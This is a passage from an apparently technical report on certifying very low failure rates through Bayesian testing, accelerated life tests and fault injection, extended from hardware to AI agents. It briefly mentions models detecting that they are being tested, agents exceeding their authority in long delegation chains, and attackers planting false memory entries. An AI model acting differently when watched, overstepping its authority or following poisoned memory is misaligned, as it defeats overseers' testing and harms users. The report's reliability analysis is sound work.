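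For a test without failures, the least favourable prior is easy to work out. The assessor has to place probability *q* somewhere at or below the goal. The worst place is exactly at the goal, because a car there is the least likely of the good cars to produce a clean record. The rest, 1 − *q*, could go anywhere above the goal. The worst place is just above the claimed bound *p*, where a car is too dangerous to satisfy the claim but otherwise as likely as possible to pass the test. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after *n* miles without a fatality:

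*q*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives about ln(19(1 − *q*)/*q*)/(*p* − *g*) miles. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the claim is that the car is as safe as a human driver, and the goal is a car 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident in the goal before road testing needs 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The same formula supplies the other rows of this table:

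| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% | Confidence after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 95% | None | 98% |

The last column shows how much of the conclusion comes from the prior. All four assessors have the same evidence, 69 million miles without a death. That evidence is weak because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of matching it. It roughly doubles the odds that the claim is true, from 9:1 to 19:1 for the assessor who began at 90%. Anyone who rejects that 90% prior has little reason to accept the result.

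The reduction in testing is also modest for very rare failures. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets a goal far below the bound *p*, the test shrinks from about 3/*p* trials to 0.75/*p*. To shorten the test by a factor of 1,000, the assessor would have to start out about 94.99% confident, which is close to assuming the conclusion, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. No amount of testing can support a bound below the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to think the car is better than that.

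A single death during testing can more than cancel the reduction in miles that prior evidence provides. After a death, the least favourable prior places the cars that meet the goal at the floor rate instead of at the goal itself. A death is almost impossible at the floor rate, so it counts strongly against the car being one of them. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor who needed 69 million miles now needs about 1.6 billion, while direct testing with one death needs about 435 million. The requirement is this large because the assessor assumed so little in advance. An assessor who could justify further beliefs, for example about how far below the goal the rate might lie, would need fewer miles.

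Prior evidence can also come from an earlier version of the system. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B then needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% confident, B needs about 170 million, far more than A did, because the assessor's strong belief that the goal was met was about A and supports B only through the comparison between them. A developer who updates a model every few weeks would need very good reasons to think that each update made the system no more dangerous.

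Such grounds are scarce for language models, as are grounds for the original belief. The evidence Zhao and colleagues have in mind comes largely from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent might be an ordinary program that blocks every deletion outside the working folder. Engineers could check that program thoroughly and justify high prior confidence that such deletions will be rare. They could not justify the same confidence if a neural network classifier did the blocking, or for harms the program does not cover.

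### When one result predicts the next

The calculations so far assume independent trials, which an assessor may reasonably doubt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this doubt with a model that has two unknowns, the failure probability *x* and the probability *λ* that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. If *λ* equals *x*, the trials are independent. If *λ* is larger, failures and successes come in runs. If *λ* is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so trials after the first add no information.

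If test results are perfectly correlated, a long record without failures is weak evidence of reliability. For example, the secondary safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. A system with a failure rate just above that target would pass any number of perfectly correlated tests with probability 0.9999.

Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought it 5% likely that successive results were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, these assessors' conservative confidence that the system met the target rose, then fell towards zero. The same eventually happens with any nonzero probability of positive correlation. The possibility of negative correlation, in which a failure makes the next trial more likely to succeed, had no noticeable effect.

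An invented example shows why confidence can fall as trials without a failure accumulate. Suppose an assessor thinks it 90% likely that a system fails once in 100,000 trials, 9% likely that it fails once in 1,000, and 1% likely that it fails once in 1,000 but the tests are so correlated that they will almost certainly show no failures. After 3,000 trials without a failure, confidence in the lower failure rate rises from 90% to 98%. After 500,000 it falls to 38%, and after a million to 0.4%. Even at the lower rate, a million trials should produce about ten failures, so uninformative tests are a much more likely explanation for seeing none.

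In practice, an assessor faced with such a record might decide that the system is better than anyone expected. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the collapse is much less severe if the assessor allows some probability that the system has no faults at all. Having no faults is plausible for a small, verified program but much less so for a large language model. They list unusually easy test cases and a judge that does not recognize failures as two ordinary causes of a misleading clean record. Both occur in tests of language models, where a third possible cause is that the model detects it is being tested. Past a certain point, the tester learns more by checking that the test can reveal a failure than by running another million trials.

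### Deciding when to accelerate

Direct testing is enough if, before release, the developer can run and judge at least as many independent trials from the conditions of use as the claim requires. The claim requires about 3/*p* trials if none fail, more if the judge misses some failures, and fewer only if the developer can defend a prior belief to people who do not share it. When direct testing is enough, it is also preferable, because it needs no model linking the test to normal use. Otherwise, the acceleration factor must be at least the number of trials required divided by the number the developer can run and judge.

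The coding agent in the previous section needed about 520,000 tasks to support a claim of one failure in 100,000. A developer who can reproduce and judge a million tasks should test directly. A developer who can manage only 50,000 needs an acceleration factor of at least 10, and that factor has to apply to every failure mode the claim covers.

Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. Estimating a rate *p* to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures, and so about 100/*p* trials. Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem after training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write more secure code. The original and retrained models typically produced no failures in 2,000 rollouts each, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Telling them apart by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

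Acceleration does not correct for a biased sample or a judge that cannot detect the failure, so a developer with either problem should fix it first. If the only problem is too few trials, knowing how much acceleration is needed helps in choosing a method. OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks would need an acceleration factor of about 55 to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, and about 55,000 to support one in a billion.

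## Accelerated ageing: testing under higher stress

Engineers usually get an acceleration factor for hardware by making it age faster. In *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, Escobar and Meeker (2006) give the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must last 10 or 15 years. Few components would fail in that time at normal temperature and voltage, so the builders raise one or both and use the results to estimate reliability under normal conditions.

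The engineer first identifies the failure mechanism, the physical process that ends a component's life, such as corrosion or the breakdown of insulation. The engineer then chooses a stress that speeds up this process, tests groups of components at several stress levels, fits a law relating life to stress, and extends it down to normal use. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers wanted to know how reliable an electronic device would be over 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. None of the 30 devices they tested at that temperature failed, which by itself shows only that fewer than about 10% fail within the length of the test. But 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C, and these failures let the engineers fit a law and estimate the device's life at 10 °C. Two stress levels are not enough to check the law, because a straight line can pass through any two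 points, so at least a third is needed to show whether the law is wrong.

### The Arrhenius and inverse power laws

For heat, the usual law is the one that Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late 1800s. It makes the speed of a simple chemical reaction proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the reaction. Reactions with a higher activation energy respond more strongly to heat. If a component fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance, its life is inversely proportional to the reaction's speed. With *E* in electronvolts (eV), the acceleration factor between a normal temperature *T*₀ and a test temperature *T*₁ is then

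exp[11,605 × *E* × (1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*₁)]

For voltage, pressure and similar loads, engineers often use the inverse power law, in which life is proportional to 1/*V*ᵝ and the acceleration factor is (*V*₁/*V*₀)ᵝ, where *V*₀ is the load in normal use and *V*₁ is the load in the test. Escobar and Meeker apply it to generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 75 samples at five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre, and after 6,480 hours 39 had not failed, including all 15 at the lowest level. The fitted exponent was about 9, so insulation at the lowest level would age about 23 times as fast as in normal use. The factor would be about 11 with an exponent of 7 and about 46 with an exponent of 11. Escobar and Meeker regard this law as mainly empirical, meaning that engineers trust it because it has often fitted their data.

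The same sensitivity affects certificates based on heat. Suppose 231 parts run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C without a failure, and the manufacturer wants to certify a failure rate at 55 °C. Multiplying the 231,000 hours of testing by the acceleration factor gives the equivalent hours of normal use, and the 3/*p* rule then gives the upper bound:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Equivalent hours at 55 °C | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
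|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 18 million | One in 6 million hours |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 5.2 million | One in 1.7 million hours |
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 1.5 million | One in 500,000 hours |
| 0 (heat has no effect) | 1 | 231,000 | One in 77,000 hours |

Lowering the activation energy from 0.7 to 0.5 eV makes the certified failure rate about 3.5 times higher on the same data. The test cannot show which row is right, because estimating an activation energy requires failures at two or more temperatures and this test produced none. The manufacturer has to take the figure from earlier experiments, where small errors have a large effect on the certified rate. A part with an activation energy of 0.7 eV lasts 2.9 times as long at 105 °C as at 125 °C, while a part with 0.5 eV lasts 2.2 times as long. If the earlier data cannot distinguish those two ratios, the failure rate extrapolated to 55 °C is uncertain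 by a factor of 3.5.

Escobar and Meeker describe a power element for which experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. For a test at 120 °C and normal use at 50 °C, that range gives an acceleration factor between 13 and 46. A certificate should use 13, rather than the mid-range value an engineer might choose as a best estimate, because the claim has to hold even if the activation energy is as low as 0.4 eV.

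The 18 million hours in the table are the total for all the parts. At a factor of 78, each part has aged by only 78,000 hours, or about nine years. Adding up the hours this way assumes that the failure rate stays constant over time. If the parts begin to wear out in their twelfth year, the manufacturer will not see this in the test, however many parts it puts in the oven.

### Tests that measure a rate and tests that look for weak points

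Engineers also use "accelerated test" for a procedure that does not estimate a failure rate. In a highly accelerated life test, or HALT, they subject a product to harsh combinations of vibration and rapid temperature changes to find out what breaks. They then look for the cause of each failure, judge whether it could occur in normal use, and change the design if it could. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky at best to predict normal performance from such results, partly because the engineers use them to change the product. Escobar and Meeker also cite a manufacturer that made a costly effort to remove a weakness that only the extreme stress had produced.

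Red-teaming and most tests with hostile prompts belong in this second group, so their failure counts have no acceleration factor attached.

### When extrapolation fails

An extrapolation is valid only if the same mechanism causes failures in the test and in normal use, and the fitted law holds at every stress level between the two. That mechanism must also not mask a second failure mechanism.

A new failure mechanism can appear when the stress is too high. Escobar and Meeker reanalysed a test of insulation for electromagnets, which engineers had run at five voltages between 100 and 361 kilovolts per millimetre to estimate the insulation's life at 50 kilovolts per millimetre. The results at the four lower voltages fell roughly on the line that the inverse power law predicts, but those at the highest did not. Insulation engineers thought that heat had built up in the samples at the highest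 voltage, an effect that was unimportant at lower voltages. Escobar and Meeker left the highest level out of their analysis.

Something similar happened when engineers tested light-emitting diodes to predict how long they would take to fade to 60% of their original brightness at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. A new failure mode appeared at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. The engineers at first included those results and obtained physically impossible lifetimes for normal use. That made the mistake noticeable, but a weaker effect of the same kind could have produced a wrong lifetime that seemed believable.

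Engineers therefore often limit the stress in advance. *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024) revisits a test of 200 capacitors meant to estimate their failure rate over ten years at 50 °C. The test could last only 300 hours, so reproducing ten years of ageing would require speeding it up by a factor of about 290. The engineers used 145 °C and 250 °C, and went no higher because they judged that the failure mechanism might change. They based that limit on their knowledge of capacitors, because the test had not yet produced any data.

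Even when the mechanism stays the same, several laws may fit the data. Escobar and Meeker report a test of metal springs in which the analysts varied the assumed relationship between compression and life. Under the logarithmic relationship common in work on metal fatigue, their best estimate was that a tenth of the springs would fail within 900 million cycles at a compression of 20 thousandths of an inch. Under a linear relationship, the estimate dropped to 84 million. The data favoured the logarithmic relationship but did not rule out the linear one. A closer fit to the test data does not always make predictions more reliable. In work related to the diode test, adding a term improved the fit at high stress, but the resulting model implied that the devices would fail sooner in normal use than in the test.

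A hidden mechanism is harder to detect. Escobar and Meeker warn that different mechanisms can speed up by different amounts, so applying a single acceleration factor to all of them can be seriously misleading. Suppose that at 125 °C a part fails by corrosion 100 times per million hours and by a second mechanism four times per million hours. Corrosion has an activation energy of 0.7 eV, but the second mechanism's is only 0.1 eV, so heat speeds it up much less. A test of 231,000 hours would probably show about 23 corrosion failures and at most one of the other kind. At 55 °C, however, the second mechanism would be the more common, causing 2.1 failures per million hours to corrosion's 1.3. An engineer who saw only corrosion failures in the test would therefore estimate 1.3 failures per million hours instead of the true total of 3.4.

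Larger acceleration factors leave more room for all these errors. Escobar and Meeker quote a 1991 warning by Evans that factors of 10 are reasonable but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". OpenAI's simulated tasks would need a factor of 55 to support a claim of one in a million, and even that factor requires unusually good evidence by Evans's standard.

### Software that ages

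One class of software failure does have a stress comparable to heat, although Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software had any. Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, argues that running programs can age because small errors accumulate in them. In a memory leak, for example, a program keeps taking memory and fails to return it, until the computer slows down or the program crashes. The code itself does not deteriorate, and restarting the program usually returns it to normal, so Trivedi describes such software as behaving as if it were ageing.

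Matias, Trivedi and Maciel adapted the hardware procedure to these failures in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (2010) and tried it on a real web server. Trivedi describes an experiment of this kind on a version of the Apache web server that leaked memory when it produced certain pages. Larger pages made the leak worse, so page size served as the stress. The experimenters counted a server process as failed when it grew beyond 100 megabytes, and measured its life in requests instead of hours. They ran seven tests at each of three page sizes and fitted an inverse power law with an exponent of about 2, so doubling the page size cuts the process's life to about a quarter.

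For pages of 200 kilobytes, which represented normal use, the law predicted that the server would last an average of about 36,500 requests. In tests at that size, it lasted an average of about 34,400, so the prediction was about 6% too high. The accelerated tests took 105,600 requests in total, while 21 tests under normal conditions would have taken about 721,000, nearly seven times as many.

This is good evidence that accelerated life testing can work for software, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The experimenters knew the mechanism before they began and could measure its progress directly. Every process was going to fail eventually, and the fitted distribution implies that lives at a given page size varied by only about 6% or 7%. The largest pages shortened life by a factor of about 15, close to the range that Evans considered reasonable. Normal life was also short enough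 to measure, so the experimenters could check their extrapolation. A developer who wants to certify a failure rate of one in a million tasks has none of these advantages unless the failure is a leak or something like it.

A tester who can measure how far a system has deteriorated does not need to wait for it to fail. For example, the tester might record memory use at intervals and estimate when it will reach the limit. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, used this kind of test on a web server that showed signs of ageing. They first ran designed experiments to find which factors made the server age, then fitted a relationship between the level of those factors and the speed of deterioration. They report that the method shortened the experiment by a factor of about 685, but this does not mean that anyone checked a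 prediction across an acceleration factor of 685.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested a simulated online bookstore in a similar way, using its rate of memory consumption as the stress and fitting an inverse power law to its failure times. In *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing*, they used accelerated testing to decide when to restart such a system before it fails. The servers that run AI models can leak memory too, and these methods should work on them with little change. By themselves, the methods do not help with a model that gives a harmful answer on a freshly started server.

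### Three ways to stress an AI system

In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) look for equivalents of heat and voltage in tests of AI. They observe that software usually does not age, and propose accelerating tests through more use per hour, harder inputs or harsher surroundings. Each method needs a different argument to connect the test with normal use.

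The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more per hour. Hong and colleagues note that a self-driving car is more likely to fail on a given day if it drives 200 miles than if it drives 20. Manufacturers test household machines this way. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, a washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week would last about ten months at 112 loads a week. This assumes that the pace doesn't change the number of loads the bearing can survive. The assumption may fail for a toaster that has no time to cool between slices, and some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

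A language model that starts afresh on every query needs no recovery time between queries, so running it faster should leave its failure rate per query unchanged and save only calendar time. If a tester compresses a year of tasks into a week for an agent that keeps a memory between tasks, the memory will contain as many entries as after a year, but the websites and files they describe will have had only a week to change. The test could therefore miss failures that arise when the agent relies on outdated information.

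Harder inputs can make a system fail more often per trial. Hong and colleagues suggest testing face recognition on identical twins, adding noise to a system's data, or attacking it with deliberately misleading inputs. If face recognition software confuses one pair of twins in 100, its failure rate in normal use still depends on how often twins appear and how often it confuses everyone else. A tester who knows how often a hard input occurs in normal use can use importance sampling to estimate the normal failure rate from the test results. Artificial noise may never occur in normal use, so the tester would instead need a law that relates the amount of noise to the failure rate and holds down to zero noise.

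Harsher surroundings include bad weather for a car and, for an agent, changed data formats or injected tool faults. Hong and colleagues also include situations outside the range of the training data. Testing in harsher surroundings helps find weaknesses, but it carries the same risk as the hottest setting in the diode test, because a system may fail in unfamiliar surroundings for reasons that never arise in familiar ones. Amplifying a model's outputs, so that answers it would rarely give become common, is another form of stress, and it too needs a justified method for estimating the normal failure rate from the rate under stress.

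In 2021, Hong and colleagues called modelling the acceleration factor the key step and said it remained to be done. Pan and colleagues summarize a 2025 experiment by Faddi and others that tested an image classifier under stress without modelling this factor. The researchers trained a neural network to sort small pictures into ten categories, then attacked it with two methods that alter the pictures slightly to cause mistakes. The stress was the size of the alterations and the mixture of attacks. They counted a wrong answer on an altered batch as a failure and tracked the count as they retrained the network. Statistical models followed the discovery of failures more closely when they included the attack mixture, the size of the alterations and the learning rate. The network's accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered as retraining continued.

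Pan and colleagues present this as a laboratory accelerated test and value it because it shows how robustness changes over time instead of reducing it to one score. Their summary gives no failure rate for ordinary pictures. To derive one from the attacks, they would have to show that the network's mistakes on ordinary and altered pictures have the same causes. That seems doubtful, since an attacker chooses alterations that mislead the network, while an ordinary picture may mislead it because of bad lighting or an unusual angle.

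### What could age in an AI system

A model's weights stay fixed during use unless someone updates them, but other conditions can change as an AI system runs. A conversation grows longer, an agent's memory fills up, and the inputs change as the world does. If one of these changes makes failures steadily more likely, a tester might be able to use it to make failures happen sooner, as engineers do with heat.

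Long conversations are the most promising case. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li, Krishnan and Padman that treats a conversation as a life test, in which an AI model's life is the number of turns before it first contradicts itself. The researchers put AI models under adversarial pressure and found that abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised the risk of a contradiction. They fitted accelerated failure time models, which can warn of the first inconsistent answer before it occurs. In the standard form that Escobar and Meeker describe, these statistical models divide a product's life under normal conditions by a factor that depends on the stress. The Arrhenius and inverse power laws are two ways to calculate that factor.

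The study therefore comes close to fitting a stress law for language models, but Pan and colleagues describe it as a way to warn of trouble in conversations that are already under pressure. Using it to certify ordinary conversations would require evidence that the same statistical model holds at much lower pressure and that contradictions arise there for the same reasons. It would also provide no information about rarer and more serious failures, which may not depend on changes of meaning.

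The number of times agents pass a task to other agents could be another stress. A 2026 study by Xu and others found that, in some systems with a central coordinator, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even though they completed more of their tasks. Testers can easily lengthen such a chain. But Pan and colleagues report only the direction of this effect, and a certificate would need the size of the effect at several chain lengths and a reason to expect the same pattern in short chains.

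An agent's accumulated memory resembles a memory leak in some respects. Pan and colleagues describe agents that keep using outdated entries because nothing removes old information or settles contradictions. Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers can also plant false entries just by sending queries, and these entries may influence the agent's later actions. Clearing the memory could remove such problems, as restarting a server clears a leak. A leak becomes more dangerous in proportion to the memory lost, but the number of entries may be a poor measure of stress on an agent, because a single false entry about which database is safe to delete could matter more than 10,000 harmless ones.

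Raising a stress cannot speed up changes in the inputs, because nobody can yet sample next year's requests. A developer can check for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of test cases at intervals. If performance worsens on those cases, something in the system has changed. If it worsens only on new requests, the conditions of use have probably moved away from those the developer tested.

Most of the recent agent studies that Pan and colleagues cite are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers constructed. Pan and colleagues want field observations to confirm the mechanisms before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. Until such observations exist, a developer who wants a stress law will have to fit and defend one for its particular system.

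For the coding agent with a target of one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, the stress might be the length of the session. Suppose that normal sessions contain 10,000 tokens, and that the developer tests 20,000 tasks at each of three greater lengths:

| Session length | Failures in 20,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 80,000 tokens | 13 |
| 160,000 tokens | 51 |
| 320,000 tokens | 205 |

In these invented results, the failure rate roughly quadruples whenever the length doubles. Extrapolating down to 10,000 tokens, three halvings below the shortest test, divides the failure rate by 64, giving an estimate of about one in 100,000. The developer would still need an upper bound that allows for errors in the fitted law. How the developer lengthens the sessions may also matter. Padding them with irrelevant text might cause failures by distracting the agent, while naturally long sessions might cause them by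 letting the agent's own mistakes accumulate.

Suppose that the agent also misreads an ambiguous instruction and deletes the wrong data once in 20,000 tasks, whatever the length of the session. This adds about one failure to each row, too few to noticeably change the pattern. But it raises the true rate in normal sessions to about six in 100,000, six times the developer's estimate. Sorting the failures by cause would probably reveal the problem, since about three failures in the 60,000 tasks would be of this kind. The developer would then have to bound these failures separately with an acceleration factor of 1, and 60,000 tasks are too few to show that they occur less than once in 100,000 tasks.

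## Fault injection: planting faults to measure what gets through

A stress law helps only with failures that become more common as the stress rises. Fault injection, which plants faults and counts how many get past the safeguards, instead treats the failure rate as a sum over all types of fault. Each term is how often a type occurs multiplied by the share of its occurrences that the safeguards miss:

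failure rate = λ₁*m*₁ + λ₂*m*₂ + λ₃*m*₃ + …

Here λ is the rate at which faults of one type arise, and *m* is the missed share, which equals 1 minus the coverage.

Suppose a system has one type of fault, which arises at 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and its safeguards miss one such fault in 100,000. The failure rate is then 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/*p* rule, about 300,000 injections with no escape would show with 95% confidence that the safeguards miss no more than one fault in 100,000. Showing the 10⁻⁹ failure rate by direct testing would take 3 billion hours, so each injection replaces 10,000 hours of use. If each injection takes a minute, one machine can finish the test in about seven months.

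This calculation treats the arrival rate as known, but it is usually an estimate with its own upper bound. In *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, White combines such bounds by adding their chances of error, which works whether or not the estimates are independent. Two bounds at 97.5% confidence therefore give a bound on the product at 95%. The tester would need about 37,000 hours of operation without a fault to bound the arrival rate, and about 370,000 injections to bound the missed share.

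When faults are of several types, the tester should plant them in their natural proportions or reweight the results afterwards. Suppose one fault in ten starts in a processor and the rest start in the wiring, and the safeguards miss one processor fault in 1,000 but no wiring faults. Overall, the safeguards miss one fault in 10,000. If only one planted fault in 100 were a processor fault, the test would, without reweighting, estimate that they miss one in 100,000.

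A tester who knows nothing about how often faults arise must assume that every hour of use contains one. The bound on the failure rate is then no lower than the bound on the share of faults missed, so planting faults does not accelerate testing.

### A simulated life test for flight computers

Hardware is the best case for this method, because engineers can measure how often components fail. White (2021), in *Establishing Fault Tolerance for a Class of Systems by Experiment*, a NASA report, considers computers that run without maintenance for a fixed period, such as a ten-hour flight. Mechanics then replace any component the system has identified as faulty. The target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight. White also wants the chance that the test gives a wrong result to be no more than one in a billion, which is far stricter than 95% confidence. Meeting this standard by flights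 alone would require 21 billion of them without a failure. To complete that many, the 7,000 aircraft of the American commercial fleet would have to fly continuously for 3,000 years.

White shortens the test by assuming that engineers have already shown that the system works when none of its components is faulty. White's example is a computer with four processors and twelve one-way links between them. Each of the 16 components has a permanent fault once in a million hours and a transient fault, which lasts a twentieth of a second, once in 100,000 hours. At those rates, only about one flight in 570 has any fault, and the tester can skip the rest. In a flight with a fault, the tester only has to watch from the fault until the system recovers, which should take no more than a quarter of a second.

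The report's main theorem tells the tester how to generate realistic faulty flights:

- The number of faults in a flight follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for events that occur independently at a constant rate.
- The times of the faults are like random points spread evenly over the flight.
- The type and location of each fault are random, with probabilities in proportion to the components' failure rates.

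These draws are independent, so a program can make them separately. By a second theorem, all orders of a given set of faults are equally likely. If a flight has one transient and one permanent fault, either is equally likely to come first, even though transient faults are ten times as common. The order matters because a permanent fault that comes first leaves only three processors to deal with the transient one.

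White then counts the worst flights as failures without simulating them. These include flights with four or more faults, and flights in which a second fault arrives before the system has had time to recover from the first. They are so rare that they use up only about 4% of the permitted failure probability. For the remaining flights with faults, the tester has to show a failure probability below about one in 1.8 million. White calculates that this takes 26 million simulated flights, nearly all with a single fault.

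If engineers can also prove that four working processors always identify a single fault within a quarter of a second, the tester needs to simulate only flights in which a fault strikes after a permanent one. White's figure then falls to 725. Both figures appear to be too low, however. White divides the permitted chance of a misleading test by the share of flights with faults, which relaxes the confidence requirement. The same step applied to a 95% requirement would permit a "probability" of 28. In addition, 21 billion real flights would include about 36 million with a fault, more than the 26 million in the simulated test. Leaving the confidence level alone gives these totals:

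| What engineers have proved about the design | White's total | Same one-in-a-billion chance of being misled | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works when no component is faulty | 26 million | 38 million | 5.5 million |
| It also identifies any single fault in time | 725 | 3,000 | 440 |

The correction does not undermine the method. A desktop computer ran 27 million simulated flights in under an hour, and the system handled every fault correctly except about one in 100,000, which it missed harmlessly because the faulty signal happened to match the correct one. But the simulation covered only the fault-diagnosis routine, with no flight software running. The proof alone reduces the number of trials needed from millions to hundreds. If the proof is wrong, the 440 trials will probably not reveal the error, because they leave out the flights that the proof covers.

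Even the weaker of the two assumptions cannot hold for a language model, because most of the model's failures are design failures, which can occur when every chip is working correctly.

### Bit flips in neural networks

The chips still need testing, and fault injection works for AI chips much as it does for aircraft. Testers usually plant a bit flip, which changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse in a stored number. Large networks have billions of weights, each with many bits, so testers flip a random sample of bits and record how often the network's answer becomes wrong.

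Many such studies choose a margin of error that is far too wide. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an estimate that 0.16% of faults cause an error, with a margin of five percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. With the standard formula, narrowing the margin to 0.1 points at 99% confidence requires injecting 48,542 faults from a list of 50,000 possible ones. The number is this high because the formula assumes that half of all faults will cause an error, which is the hardest case to estimate. Assuming a share of 0.16% instead reduces it to about 8,800.

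The tester does not know the true share in advance, so Ruospo and colleagues inject faults in batches and recalculate the margin from the errors seen so far. They checked this method on two small image classifiers where they could also inject every fault on the list. For a margin of 0.01 points, it needed about 66% fewer injections than the standard formula on one network and 90% fewer on the other. Earlier batch methods had already achieved most of that saving. A certificate needs only an upper bound, so the tester can use the 3/*p* rule, under which 3,000 random bit flips with no wrong answer put the share below 0.1%.

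The result also depends on what the network is processing when the fault strikes. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, ran two vision transformers, a type of network that classifies images, on graphics chips in a neutron beam about a billion times as intense as natural radiation. Each network processed sets of 32 images, chosen either at random or because the network was most or least confident about them. The researchers counted errors that changed the network's answer.

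The least confident sets produced 7.79 times as many errors as the random ones on average. This is probably because a small disturbance can change the answer when a network is nearly undecided, for example between an ambulance and a fire engine. A random set of 32 images has a 72% chance of including none of the hardest 1%, so small random sets can substantially underestimate how often faults cause errors. The exact ratio is uncertain because the error counts were small. At the average dose, the published rates correspond to about 27 errors for each of the least confident sets and two to six for each of the others. The most confident sets even had about twice as many errors as the random ones, although they should have had the fewest.

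Ahmadilivani and colleagues also used software to simulate faults across all the images that the networks normally classified correctly. Faults changed the answer about 51% of the time in the sets of images where the networks were least confident and 1.5% of the time where they were most confident. The averages for the two networks were 2.7% and 4.5%. The average is the right figure for a certificate if the images in deployment resemble the dataset. If they are harder, the tester has to reweight the results by confidence.

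The beam tests show that fault injection can be used to estimate very low failure rates when the natural arrival rate of the particles is known. The natural rate at sea level is usually assumed to be about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. At that rate, the average dose in each test was equivalent to more than 2 billion hours of use, and even the images classified with the least confidence would have one changed answer in about 90 million hours.

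Planting the faults in software is cheaper, but the tester has to decide what a fault looks like. In another experiment from the same paper, researchers injected faults into four representations of one arithmetic unit. The share that corrupted the output was 5% in an emulated circuit, 33% in a high-level model, 64% in a detailed logic simulation and 87% in a structural simulation. The representations contain different numbers of storage elements, which explains part of the gap. A certificate that relied on the 5% figure when the true share was 87% would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 16.

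### Design faults and fault seeding

For design faults, both terms of the formula are uncertain. An engineer can look up how often a processor fails, but not how often a language model acquires a tendency to delete the wrong files. Planted faults are also limited to those someone thought of, so natural ones may be subtler.

Software engineers have long used a version of injection that avoids the first problem by counting faults instead of measuring their arrival. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s and called it error seeding. Suppose a developer plants 100 faults in a program, and testers who do not know where they are find 80 of them along with 40 natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 80% of the natural faults too, so the program began with about 50 and about ten remain. If natural faults are harder to find and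 the testers have found only half of them, 40 remain.

Studies comparing planted faults with real ones have had mixed results. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that mutants, which are small automatic changes to a program, were about as easy to detect as real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that common mutants were good stand-ins for 73% of them. That is good enough for comparing two sets of tests. But if the safeguards catch every fault of the kind that mutants imitate, every fault that gets through belongs to the other 27%, about which the mutants provide no evidence.

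Seeding can show that testing is incomplete, but even an accurate count of the remaining faults would not give the program's failure rate, which also depends on how often users trigger each fault.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to hardware faults are tool faults, such as a command timing out, a service returning data in a new format, or a search returning an outdated page. Developers have begun to plant such faults. Pan and colleagues cite AgentChaos, a 2026 program by Tan and others for injecting faults into agent systems. Tool faults suit this method because operators can use their logs to measure how often each one occurs.

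Suppose the coding agent's target is one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, and in one of every 2,000 logged tasks, a deletion command times out after it has already run. The agent might then repeat the command and delete something else. To keep such failures below one in 100,000 tasks, the agent must mishandle fewer than 2% of these timeouts. About 150 injected timeouts without a failure would show this, whereas testing on ordinary tasks would take 300,000 without a failure. The 150 timeouts should occur in different tasks drawn from real use.

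The result would cover only failures that begin with such a timeout, and those failures alone would use up the whole permitted rate. The developer wanted to know how often the agent misreads its instructions, but the logs do not record those misreadings as faults.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

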